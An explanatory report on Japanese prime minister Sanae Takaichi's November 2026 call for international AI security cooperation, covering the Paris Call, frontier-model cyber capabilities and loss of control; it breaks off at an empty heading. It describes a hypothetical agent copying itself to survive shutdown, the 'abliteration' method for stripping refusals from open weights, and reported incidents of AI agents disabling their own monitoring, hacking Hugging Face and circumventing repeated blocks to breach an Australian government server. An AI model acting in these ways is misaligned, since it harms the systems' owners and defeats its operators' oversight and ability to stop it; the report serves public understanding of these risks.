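# Sanae Takaichi's call for international cooperation on AI security at the French-hosted meeting of 9 November 2026

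## Background on the people, institutions and terms

On 9 November 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, joined by video a meeting on artificial intelligence and security that President Emmanuel Macron hosted at the Élysée, the French presidential palace. Jiji Press (2026) reported in *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* that she named two dangers of the most advanced AI, its use in cyberattacks and loss of control, and argued that governments have to respond together because the effects cross borders. The meeting produced a non-binding declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security ("the Paris Call"). Sources disagree on whether Japan signed it. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists Japan as a signatory, but Ziegler (2026) reported in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen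 Regeln aber nicht zu* that Takaichi did not sign.

### Takaichi and Macron

Takaichi has been prime minister since October 2025. She leads the Liberal Democratic Party, the conservative party that has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955. She was previously minister for economic security, a post that covers supply chains and sensitive technology.

Takaichi supports the development of AI. On 10 July 2026 she chaired a meeting of the government's AI strategy headquarters, which settled the draft of Japan's second basic plan for AI. Her remarks there, recorded by the prime minister's office (首相官邸) in *人工知能戦略本部* (2026), are mostly about investment in robots, AI for particular industries, and what she calls "Japan AX", an AI transformation of the whole society that is to start with the government's own offices. She also addressed risk as part of the same programme. The only example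 of a new risk she gave in July was misuse in cyberattacks, and her November speech added a second danger, loss of control.

Macron convened the November meeting as President of the French Republic. It was not a G7 event, although France also holds the 2026 presidency of the G7, the group of seven large rich democracies to which Japan belongs. Élysée's *Communiqué : réunion IA et sécurité* (2026) calls the meeting a continuation of the session of 17 June, when leaders at the G7 summit in Évian met the heads of AI laboratories. ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026) covered that session on the day. The guest list for the November meeting went well beyond the G7 and included the leaders of Bahrain and Sierra Leone.

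The meeting also appeared under two other labels. Three days beforehand, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) placed Macron's invitations to researchers and industry figures under the name "Global Tech Thinkers". The Élysée's *9ème édition du Forum de Paris sur la Paix* (2026) covers the session in an account of the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on international cooperation that took place in Paris on 9 and 10 November.

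### Frontier models and AI agents

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write software or explain a chemistry paper, whereas older AI programs did one job each. A model that was at the frontier two years ago may now be ordinary. There is no agreed list of frontier models, and the Paris Call does not define the term, though its signatories use it throughout.

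Officials and the press also use other names for roughly the same systems. Takaichi's usual Japanese phrase translates as "high-performance AI", Jiji Press used "cutting-edge AI" in its English report of her speech, and the Élysée wrote about "the most advanced AI models".

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal. A chatbot asked how to find a weakness in a company's website produces text, which a person then has to act on. An agent can read the site's code, pick a likely flaw, write and run a small program to exploit it, read the error message and try again, perhaps hundreds of times, with nobody approving each step. Attackers can use the same process as site owners looking for flaws to patch, so governments tend to see frontier models as both a threat to their computer systems and a means of protecting them.

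AI has become capable enough at hacking that in April 2026 the American company Anthropic restricted access to one of its models, Claude Mythos Preview. According to 首相官邸's *サイバーセキュリティに関する関係閣僚会議* (2026), Takaichi told her ministers on 26 October to bring forward checks in which high-performance AI searches the government's own systems for vulnerabilities, and to speed up a scheme in which elite testers use such AI in mock attacks on other systems. Her order does not show how well such AI works, but the accelerated timetable for every ministry suggests that the government sees AI hacking as more than a speculative worry.

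### Safety and security

Specialists often distinguish AI safety from AI security. AI safety means preventing harm caused by the system's own faults or unintended behaviour, while AI security means preventing misuse and attack. A rough test is whether an adversary is involved. A medical chatbot recommending the wrong dose is a safety problem, whereas a criminal getting a model to write a virus, or a spy stealing the model from its developer's servers, is a security problem.

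By this test, cyberattacks are a matter of security and loss of control is a matter of safety, but Takaichi presented both as new "security challenges", according to Jiji Press.

Like her, official texts often blur "safety" and "security". The French presidency (Élysée) published the declaration in English as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and in French as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificiel* (2026). The English title has two nouns where the French has only *sécurité*, so English and French readers who go by the titles may form different ideas of what the document is about. The opening of the French text does include both ideas, as adjectives, in the wish for an AI that is *sûre* (safe) and *sécurisée* (secure).

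The names of government AI institutes do not clearly separate safety work from security work. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and under the new name it shares the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Japan's institute kept "safety" in its name, but Takaichi's October instructions call for its expertise to be used in checking government systems for vulnerabilities, which is security work.

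Some of this is loose drafting, but safety and security also overlap. If a bank sets an agent to probe its own network for weaknesses and the agent continues into a supplier's network, the supplier has suffered a cyberattack that the bank never intended. A safety specialist and a security specialist could both see the case as part of their field, and they would probably want to see the same logs.

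The Paris Call distinguishes the harms more clearly in its body than in its titles. Its first commitment, to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, lists two groups of dangers. The first is dangerous misuse, in cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials. The second, which includes loss of control, is the risk from growing autonomy or from misalignment, which means that a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intended.

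### Loss of control

Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably correct or stop it.

Suppose a shopkeeper puts an AI agent in charge of her website and tells it to keep the site online as cheaply as possible. One night the agent deletes the backups to save on storage. She didn't want that, but she notices in the morning, switches the agent off and hires someone to repair the damage. The mistake only costs her money, because the off switch worked.

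Now suppose the agent had earlier put a copy of itself on a rented server as a precaution against outages, and the copy restarts the original whenever it goes down. The shopkeeper switches the agent off, and it comes back. She changes her password, but the copy has its own key. This is a very small example of loss of control. It happened because the agent had a goal that was easier to reach while it was running, and nobody had ruled out the steps that kept it running. The software doesn't need to be conscious or malicious for this to happen.

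Governments at the first AI summit, in 2023, recognised the difficulty of keeping control of more capable and autonomous systems as one of the risks of AI, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis from RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a document from July 2026, lists the assessment of loss-of-control risk separately from the ordinary evaluation of systems. Its inclusion among research priorities suggests that the methods for measuring this risk are not settled.

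### Open-weight models

Whether anyone can stop a model depends partly on who holds it. Training a model means adjusting a very large set of numbers, its parameters or "weights", until the outputs are good. Many companies keep the weights on their own servers, and customers send requests and get answers. Such a company can refuse a request, ban a user or withdraw the model.

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run or alter. Researchers can examine the model directly, and a small country or company can use it without depending on a foreign supplier. But the developer cannot shut down a copy on somebody else's machine. In the Paris Call, developers commit to mechanisms for shutting down model operations "within their control", so the commitment does not cover downloaded copies.

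Anyone with a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. In one common method, called "abliteration", the user compares the model's internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on requests it answers, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the weights to suppress it. The model then answers nearly everything. The developers who signed the Paris Call acknowledge this risk by name, and in the same sentence they speak of preserving the benefits of open-weight development.

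### AI safety institutes and independent evaluation

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests AI models and studies their risks. Japan's and Britain's are both abbreviated AISI. In a typical test, staff might give an agent a practice network with known flaws and record how far it gets, or spend days trying to prompt a model into bypassing its safeguards, which is called red-teaming. They then report to the government and usually to the developer as well. An institute can find that a model is dangerous, but it is generally not a regulator, and the power to keep the model off the market, if anyone has it, lies with another body.

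In July Takaichi promised to strengthen the functions and organisation of Japan's institute, and to review the country's AI law and related rules, so that the government can evaluate high-performance AI. Several countries' institutes work together in a network now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". The Paris Call gives the network a role in making test results comparable between countries.

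Independent evaluation is the testing of a model by a qualified body other than its developer, such as a government institute, a university group or a private organisation. The case for it is the same as the case for outside auditors, since a developer that has spent a fortune on a model has an obvious interest in a good result. Its weakness is that outsiders can test a closed model only as deeply as the developer lets them, and a short trial of the public version may miss what the developer's own staff could find in a month. Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* reported Macron as saying that the participants had committed to improving independent assessments. The value of that commitment depends heavily on how much access the evaluators get.

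### Declarations and treaties

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Governments negotiate and sign it, and in most cases each then ratifies it by its own procedure. In Japan, an important treaty needs the approval of the Diet, the national parliament. Once a treaty is in force, a state that breaks it violates international law, and the other parties can demand a remedy.

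A non-binding declaration is a public statement of what its signatories intend to do. It needs no ratification, and the only penalty for ignoring it is damage to the signatory's reputation. The Paris Call is a non-binding declaration. The Dutch government classifies it as a "diplomatic statement", and the text has no clauses on ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. Its signatories also include companies such as OpenAI and Microsoft, which could not ordinarily be parties to a treaty between states. The word "commit", which appears many times, expresses a political promise. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the French group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks teeth.

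Leaders can agree on a non-binding text in a day, companies can join it, and a government can later write its promises into national law. But non-binding texts also come with less paperwork. A treaty normally has a depositary, an office that keeps the signed original and the official list of parties. For the Paris Call, signatories posted copies on their own websites under different titles. The text is a "call" in the French version, a "declaration" on the Dutch site, and a "joint declaration" in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This may help explain why it is unclear whether Japan signed.

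Calling a document a "statement" or a "declaration" makes no legal difference here, but diplomats and their critics read meaning into the choice. According to an analysis on eTrade for all, ending the 2025 Paris summit with a "statement" instead of a "declaration" was a sign of deliberately lower ambition.

### The AI summits

Britain began the series of international AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next one in Seoul in May 2024. France followed in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and India hosted one in New Delhi in February 2026. Macron's November 2026 meeting was not part of this series. Takaichi used it to repeat that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon.

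## The meeting of 9 November 2026 and what Takaichi said

### Place, time and format

The meeting took place on a Monday at the Élysée, with some participants in the room and many others joining by video. Hosts, guests and reporters described it differently. The Élysée's page about the Paris Peace Forum called it a working session by videoconference, the British government called it a call, and the caption to Ziegler's photograph called it an international AI summit. In a post on X that Stanciuc reproduced, Macron wrote that he had brought people together "à Paris et en visio" (in Paris and by video). The French presidency's photograph shows a room in the palace, with leaders and AI executives joining by video link. Takaichi attended online, but "online meeting" does not accurately describe the whole event.

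About fifty people took part. Macron's post gives that figure for the people in Paris and those on video combined, while the Élysée's page and Stanciuc's article give it for those on video alone. The difference hardly matters, and all three versions probably come from the French presidency, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Downing Street published its account of the discussion at 18:18 Paris time, after 2 a.m. on 10 November in Tokyo. The Élysée posted the Paris Call at 20:35. Officials had presumably negotiated most of the text beforehand, since governments and companies rarely write a list of joint commitments during a video call. Speaking at the meeting was separate from signing the declaration, and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part although his government did not sign.

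The Paris Peace Forum opened the same day elsewhere, at the Palais de Chaillot. The theme of this ninth edition was "From sovereignty to cooperation", and AI was one of the main subjects. On the second day, Macron attended a summit there on the protection, health and education of children in the age of AI, which ended with promises to test AI tools for children before children use them. The security meeting is best understood as a separate, invitation-only session, held when many people who work on international cooperation were already in Paris.

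Takaichi had taken part in the G7 talks in Évian that led to the November meeting. According to the prime minister's office (首相官邸), the programme for her third day there, 17 June, included a working lunch on "ensuring the safe, rapid and efficient adoption of AI". The lunch's title paired safety with speed, and she called for both in her November speech.

### Who took part

The Élysée's communiqué lists these participants besides Macron:

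- The heads of state or government of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
- The US Treasury secretary.
- Representatives of the United Nations and of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that compares and coordinates their economic policies.
- The heads of seven AI companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Sakana AI.
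- Researchers, of whom the Élysée names only Yoshua Bengio, and representatives of civil society.

If each of these governments, organisations and companies sent one person, they account for eighteen of the fifty participants, or twenty with Macron and Bengio. That leaves about thirty unnamed. Three days earlier, Intelligence Online had described the guests as European AI practitioners and researchers, who may well make up much of the remainder.

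The companies on the list do different kinds of AI work, and Google and Meta are not among them. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both took part, build frontier models. Microsoft, whose president, Brad Smith, joined by video, sells AI to a large share of the world's offices. Mistral AI, led by Arthur Mensch, is France's best-known developer, and Black Forest Labs is a German company that makes image generators. Hugging Face runs the website from which much of the world downloads open-weight models, so it is obviously relevant to a discussion of who can switch a model off.

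Sakana AI, a Tokyo start-up, was the only Japanese company. It already had a link to France through a memorandum with Current AI, a partnership for public-interest AI that began at the 2025 Paris summit. According to the Japanese foreign ministry's summary of a 1 April agreement between Takaichi and Macron, the two leaders had welcomed the memorandum (外務省, 2026).

The list of countries is odd for a meeting about a worldwide problem. Half of the eight visiting leaders were European, and Japan was the only East Asian country. Germany and Italy are not on the list, although they belong to the G7. South Korea and India, which have both hosted AI summits, are also missing, as is China, whose companies also build advanced models. The United States, where most of the companies whose models worry people are based, sent its Treasury secretary. The Treasury has an interest in the subject because it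 deals with bank security and sanctions against hackers, but it doesn't set American policy on testing AI models.

### Macron's summary and Burnham's remarks

Macron wrote on X that evening that AI was advancing very fast and that this had already brought real risks to "our collective security". He said the participants agreed on the diagnosis and had to act together. He also said he had obtained commitments from everyone on three priorities: to assess the risks of the most advanced models better, "independently and publicly"; to share alerts better when a serious incident happens; and to make the people who develop models take responsibility ("responsabiliser").

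The last verb is hard to translate. Open Magazine translated it as holding developers accountable, which in English suggests that they will have to answer for what they have done, perhaps in court. The French verb is often softer. For example, it can describe a parent giving a teenager a house key and a talk about locking up. Macron may have meant the stronger sense, but the post doesn't make that clear. "Publicly" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that evaluators publish their results or that public bodies do the evaluating.

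Macron's phrase "from everyone" also needs caution, because Bessent was in the meeting and the United States did not sign the declaration. Macron may have been counting spoken support, or he may have overstated the agreement. His post is good evidence of what France wanted from the meeting, but weaker evidence of what each participant agreed to.

*PM call with President Macron of France* (2026), published by the British Prime Minister's Office, summarises the remarks of another leader, Prime Minister Andy Burnham. He thanked Macron for his work on cooperation and spoke about the good AI could do, such as in treating cancer and dementia. He asked governments to be clear-eyed about the risks and offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. He said AI would be at the top of the agenda when Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of the largest economies, and that Britain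 would work on international AI standards.

The executives' contributions are harder to trace. Macron summarised the outcome and Burnham's office summarised what Burnham said, but neither account includes what Altman or Amodei told the politicians.

### The speech, point by point

The main source for Takaichi's speech is a five-sentence Jiji Press report, *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting*, with a photograph from her X account. It paraphrases her in English throughout, so individual words may not reflect her own. She may also have given details that the report left out for lack of space, though a speaker in a session of fifty people has little time.

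She began with the two dangers, cyberattacks and loss of control. Jiji's report introduces them with "such as", so they are only examples. She could have added help with biological weapons, which the Paris Call covers, and nothing in the report suggests she thinks it unimportant.

Takaichi had an obvious reason to mention cyberattacks, since she had met her ministers on 26 October and 6 November to discuss a wave of attacks on Japanese companies and the resulting leaks of personal data. Her reason for mentioning loss of control is less obvious. According to the remarks her office published, she spoke at both of those meetings only about attacks by people, never about an AI system that its operators cannot stop. She probably raised it in Paris because she was addressing a different audience, though her government's thinking may have changed in three days. Bengio has campaigned on loss of control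 for years, and the declaration under consideration in Paris mentioned it by name. Her listing it there shows that Japan accepts it as a proper subject for diplomacy, but not that Japanese ministries have begun to prepare for it.

Next she argued that the impact crosses national borders and that international cooperation is therefore essential.

Third, she stressed the importance of deepening international discussion on how to encourage innovation while dealing with risks. She regularly pairs these two aims in her diplomacy. In April, she and Macron agreed in a joint statement on AI, 外務省's *人工知能（AI）分野における協力に関する日仏共同声明*, to promote innovation while appropriately reducing the risks that come with it. In July, according to 首相官邸, she told her AI strategy headquarters that high-performance AI would directly help solve Japan's problems and strengthen the country, then mentioned new risks in the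 same sentence. It's fair to conclude that she doesn't regard AI mainly as a threat, and that she would support only reluctantly any agreement that slowed its adoption in Japan.

According to Jiji, she asked for discussion under this heading. According to Ziegler's caption, she spoke in favour of better regulation of AI systems, which goes a good deal further, since a government can discuss innovation and risk without regulating anything. Jiji's account fits better with her earlier statements, in which she usually spoke of "trustworthy" AI and regulatory reform partly meant removing old rules that hinder its use. Her promised review of Japan's AI law does show that regulation has a place in her programme, but there is little reason to think that she used this speech to demand it from others.

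She then said that Japan wants to host an AI summit soon. Macron had already supported the idea in April.

Finally, she said she hoped Japan would help advance international cooperation under an "evolved" free and open Indo-Pacific. "Free and open Indo-Pacific" is the name of a Japanese foreign policy that Shinzo Abe launched in 2016, when he was prime minister. It envisions a region joined by open sea lanes, free trade and the rule of law, and many governments have seen it as a response to China's growing influence. "Evolved" refers to an updated version under Takaichi. Jiji does not explain how the update relates to AI.

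The connection isn't easy to guess either. Finland, Norway and Sierra Leone have no coast on the Indian or the Pacific Ocean, and distance doesn't slow the spread of stolen passwords. The phrase may have become a standard closing for Japanese speeches abroad. Or Takaichi may want Japan to use the summit to bring Asian countries into arrangements that Europeans and Americans have mostly designed so far. That would be a valuable contribution, given how few Asian leaders were at the meeting. But many people associate the policy behind the phrase with balancing China, so linking AI cooperation to it could make it harder to include China.

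Burnham made much the same points as Takaichi, saying that AI brings benefits and risks, that countries must cooperate, and that his country would soon host an event. Takaichi was more specific about the risks, since the British readout lists none. Burnham gave more detail about what his country would contribute. Jiji reports no comparable offer from Takaichi, although Japan has an institute of its own.

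### Does the argument from borders work?

The centre of the speech is a short argument. In steps, it runs like this:

1. The most advanced AI creates new dangers to security, including cyberattacks and loss of control.
2. The effects of these dangers cross national borders.
3. Therefore international cooperation is essential.

The conclusion also depends on the premise that no country can deal adequately on its own with harm that comes across its borders. Takaichi probably took this for granted, as would most of her listeners, but it is true of only some harms. Millions of junk emails cross borders every hour, for example, and a decent filter at the receiving end deals with most of them without international cooperation.

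Cyberattacks fall somewhere in between. A gang might live in one country, rent servers in a second, use an AI agent from a company in a third, and lock up the records of a hospital in Osaka. Japan could do quite a lot about this alone. The hospital could patch its software and keep backups that the gang can't reach, and the police could warn other hospitals. But Japan could not arrest the gang or order a foreign company to close the gang's account, and it might not know that the same people attacked a Dutch clinic the week before. It would need a different government's help with each of these. The Dutch would probably help, but the country where the gang lives might not.

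An example was in the news on the day of the meeting. France accused Iran of an attack in October on the refrigeration systems of about 700 retail sites, according to a CNN report that Open Magazine summarised. The attackers made cooling units defrost, which spoiled food and caused fires. The harm crossed a border, whether or not the attackers used AI. France did turn to its partners, summoning the Iranian ambassador and beginning to press for European Union sanctions. But if the accusation is right, the country the attack came from would never have cooperated, and sanctions could only follow the damage. Better protection for the refrigerators would have saved the food, and the supermarkets and French regulators could have arranged that themselves.

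The second premise is less secure for loss of control. An agent that misbehaves inside its developer's own network may be a problem only for that developer. The effects cross a border when the agent gets into systems abroad, or when copies of it run on rented machines in several countries. In the second case, each country has to find and stop the copies on its own territory. Judging how likely either case is requires evidence about current models, which Takaichi did not give in her speech.

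Even so, Takaichi's argument is in one way stronger for loss of control than for cyberattacks. A country can defend itself to some degree against hackers anywhere, but Japan cannot prevent an accident at a laboratory in California. The Japanese government can test a foreign model before its ministries use it, but refusing to buy the model does not make the developer more careful. The American authorities could do that, at least in principle. For a country that mostly uses frontier models built elsewhere, cooperation is a way to gain some influence over decisions made by others that affect it.

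Takaichi could also have made an argument about incentives, though Jiji doesn't report her doing so. A government that makes its own developers spend an extra three months on testing bears the whole burden, in sales lost to rival countries and complaints from the developers, while much of the added safety benefits people abroad. Each government therefore has a reason to wait for the others, even if all of them would prefer that everyone tested. An agreement can solve this problem if it includes the countries where the developers are. This is a better argument for cooperation than borders alone, but it is also more demanding, because nine willing governments cannot solve the problem if the United States in effect only sends an observer and China doesn't take part.

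Takaichi clearly sees value in national action too. Three days before the speech, according to 首相官邸, she told ministers that her cabinet had released about 10 billion yen from reserve funds for immediate measures against cyberattacks. She asked for operators of essential infrastructure to report attacks to the National Cybersecurity Office, the cabinet body that coordinates Japan's cyber defence, within hours if possible, and at the latest the same day. International cooperation depends on this reporting, because the Japanese government cannot warn France about an attack it hasn't heard of.

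### What she left open

Takaichi's speech, as Jiji reported it, doesn't specify what kind of cooperation is needed. She had several arrangements to choose from, some of them already running. Japan and France have a regular channel between senior officials. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI* (2026) describes its first meeting, held in Paris on 19 June, with one session for governments and another that included companies. The G7's digital ministers met online on 20 October, and 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the chair issued a statement on AI security and that one option was to set up a high-level group of experts on frontier AI. Macron's meeting, which brought company heads together with prime ministers, was a third format, and the summit Takaichi wants to host would be a fourth.

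These formats suit different jobs. Warnings about an attack in progress have to arrive within hours and often contain details the victim would rather keep private, so a small group of agencies that trust each other will handle them better than a large one. Common tests for models require technical staff and access to the models, so developers have to take part. Limits on what developers may build or release would need the governments that have authority over them and a way to check compliance. A summit can launch any of these efforts but can't carry them on between meetings.

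Takaichi has been much more concrete at home. On 26 October, according to the Prime Minister's Office (首相官邸), she told the minister for cyber security to work closely with allies, like-minded countries and foreign agencies on tasks such as identifying who is behind an attack. Her call to the "international community" two weeks later, as Jiji summarised it, included no task, responsible minister or indication of which partners she meant. A leader may have good reasons to be vague in front of fifty people, especially when she hopes to invite many of their governments to a summit whose agenda is still open, but almost any government could agree with her call without changing what it does.

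She also left open whether cooperation should be binding and whether it should include China. If Japan did sign the Paris Call, the Call's commitments on testing and shutting models down would fill some of the gaps.

The most difficult omission is how to handle conflicts between innovation and reducing risk, where "at the same time" gives no guidance. Suppose a developer has a model that is very good at finding flaws in banking software. Japanese banks want it now to repair their systems, and criminals would want it just as much. Waiting three months for independent evaluation would protect the banks from some attacks and leave them open to others. Somebody has to decide whether to wait, and how bad a test result must be to block the release. Takaichi asked for international discussion of the general problem, but the reported speech contains no view of her own on what that threshold should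 be.

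## The evidence for the two risks she named

Takaichi gave no evidence for either danger in the reported speech, although quite a lot was available by November 2026. Outside testers had measured how well the newest models attack software, and an American company's agent had broken into an Australian government server. There is good evidence of what models can do in cyberattacks, but much less of what criminals and spies have done with them. The evidence for loss of control comes mainly from real incidents with known dates and victims, but these did little damage, and specialists disagree about whether they point to anything worse.

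### How a model helps an attacker or a defender

A break-in that relies on a software flaw takes two steps. The first is to find the flaw, or vulnerability. For example, a booking program might set aside enough memory for a name of 100 letters but never check the length. A longer name spills into adjacent memory, and usually the program just crashes. The second step is to write an exploit, an input that turns the flaw into something useful. Here it would be a very long name, built so that the part that spills over makes the computer follow the attacker's instructions. Few people can do this well, and they are expensive to hire.

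An AI agent can work through both steps by trial and error because program code is text. Anyone with enough money can also run a thousand copies of a model on a thousand programs, day and night, whereas a skilled human tester examines one program at a time.

Defenders can run the same models over their own code, and a working exploit shows their engineers that a flaw is real and needs fixing soon. But then somebody has to write the patch and every customer has to install it, while an attacker needs only one customer who hasn't. A new model therefore helps defenders most if they get it first and have time to use it.

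### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic acted on roughly this reasoning. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company wrote that AI could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to people with no commitment to using them safely. Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model, and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its strength in coding and reasoning. If that's right, any developer who builds a model that is much better at coding should expect it to be better at hacking too.

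According to Anthropic, the model had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's makers did not know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another had been in FFmpeg, a video tool that many other programs use, for 16 years, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times.

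Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to organisations that could use it for defence. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They search their own systems and open-source code for flaws and fix them. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In October 2026 it announced that the members would move into a larger programme with three tiers of access for qualifying security professionals.

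All of this came from the company that makes the model, and calling its own product "too dangerous to release" also makes it sound impressive. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the security expert Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt. The essay identifies the central question as whether older models could do largely the same things. If they could, holding back Mythos Preview would protect very little.

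### What outside testers found

In June 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI addressed that question in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, which treats finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills and reaches a different answer for each.

For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into a single index. Scores had risen in a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. The estimate is rough, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. At the earlier pace, models would have reached Mythos Preview's level around November 2026, the month of Takaichi's speech. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend.

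Epoch found two reasons why some comparisons of the two models had shown little difference. Some used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one the Glasswing partners received, and on several of the tests both models scored close to the maximum.

The evidence on finding flaws looks dramatic at first. Epoch counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations and found that they exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also brought a great deal of money, and people who search much harder will find more with almost any tool. AISLE, a start-up, says that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in millions of lines of code, so this doesn't settle the matter.)

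Curl, a very heavily audited code library, was a harder test for Mythos Preview. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

Epoch concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws and that the practical gain from Mythos Preview was unclear. Its advantage is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are severe. That could still matter a lot, because people have to check whatever the model reports.

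The sceptics were partly right, but their point isn't very reassuring. If cheaper models can already find many of the flaws, restricting one model deals with only part of the problem. Anthropic also seems to have been right about exploitation, the step that turns a flaw into an attack.

Britain's AI Security Institute also tested the model, partly on simulated networks where an agent has to complete a long chain of steps. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. According to Epoch, it completed one simulation, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, while every other model failed all ten. But the simulated networks were vulnerable, and Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. That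 uncertainty may give some comfort to a central bank, but probably shouldn't reassure a small hospital with few IT staff.

Sources also disagree somewhat about how much the model can do alone. Anthropic says the model found nearly all of the flaws without human steering. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), which drew on several early users, put more weight on the people who direct such models and check their output. Both accounts could be true, since finding a flaw is a much narrower job than running a security team or a criminal campaign.

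### AI in real attacks

There is less evidence about real attackers. According to foxphilip's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical, but the 2026 edition cites actual incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level groups. "Semi-autonomous" implies that people still made some decisions.

Part of the difficulty is that outsiders cannot easily tell whether an attacker used AI. A victim's logs record the commands that reached the server but may not show whether a person or a program wrote them. The developer of a closed model can review its customers' requests, but no outsider can do this when an attacker runs an open-weight model on their own machine. The wave of attacks on Japanese companies that autumn therefore does not in itself show whether attackers were using AI.

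One very well-documented attack had no human attacker. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, whose head later joined Macron's meeting along with Sam Altman. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that OpenAI called it the first known autonomous AI cyberattack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch's index. Kristen Moore, a scientist at Australia's national research agency, told the science news site Scimex (2026) that nobody had instructed the models to attack an outside organisation.

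The hack shows that current models can break into a real company's systems, which tests on a practice network cannot show. It is also an example of safety and security overlapping, because the agents acted against their operators' intentions.

### The Medicare breach

The clearest cross-border case happened a month before the Hugging Face hack, but the Australian government did not hear of it until September. Services Australia, which administers the country's public health insurance scheme, Medicare, runs a public website with statistics on matters such as spending.

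On 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia), OpenAI's research team had an internal model research public spending on medicine. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that a website repeatedly blocked the model, which tried other routes until one worked. He said it then accessed public and non-public files and wrote files to an internal server (Prime Minister of Australia, *Press conference*, 2026).

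According to documents that the government later tabled in parliament, reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. OpenAI wrote to Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed personal information, deleted data or kept a way back in.

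OpenAI sent that email on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of past agent runs. OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done for up to 54 days, and it then knew for at least another 29 days without telling the Australians. Better monitoring would have shortened the first period, but the second lasted until someone at OpenAI decided to write.

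The Australian side also lost time. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, and staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. They took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese told Altman that both the delay and how OpenAI had given notice were unacceptable.

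This incident supports Takaichi's argument about borders better than anything in the reported speech. An American company's agent breached an Australian government server, so neither country had all the information. As with the French refrigerators, better protection at home would have prevented the damage. But Australia couldn't inspect OpenAI's records to learn what else the agent had tried, and it depended on the company to report the breach.

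Australia needed fairly little from abroad, just a prompt message to the right office with enough detail to act on. Its response has been mostly national. On 10 November, the day after the Paris meeting, the government accepted 18 recommendations from an urgent review. One is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), and the government is also weighing an offence of "failure to prevent". ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported plans for a regulator. Such rules could be hard to enforce against a company whose staff and servers are in another country, which is one reason the Paris Call's promises on sharing alerts matter.

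### How many incidents there are

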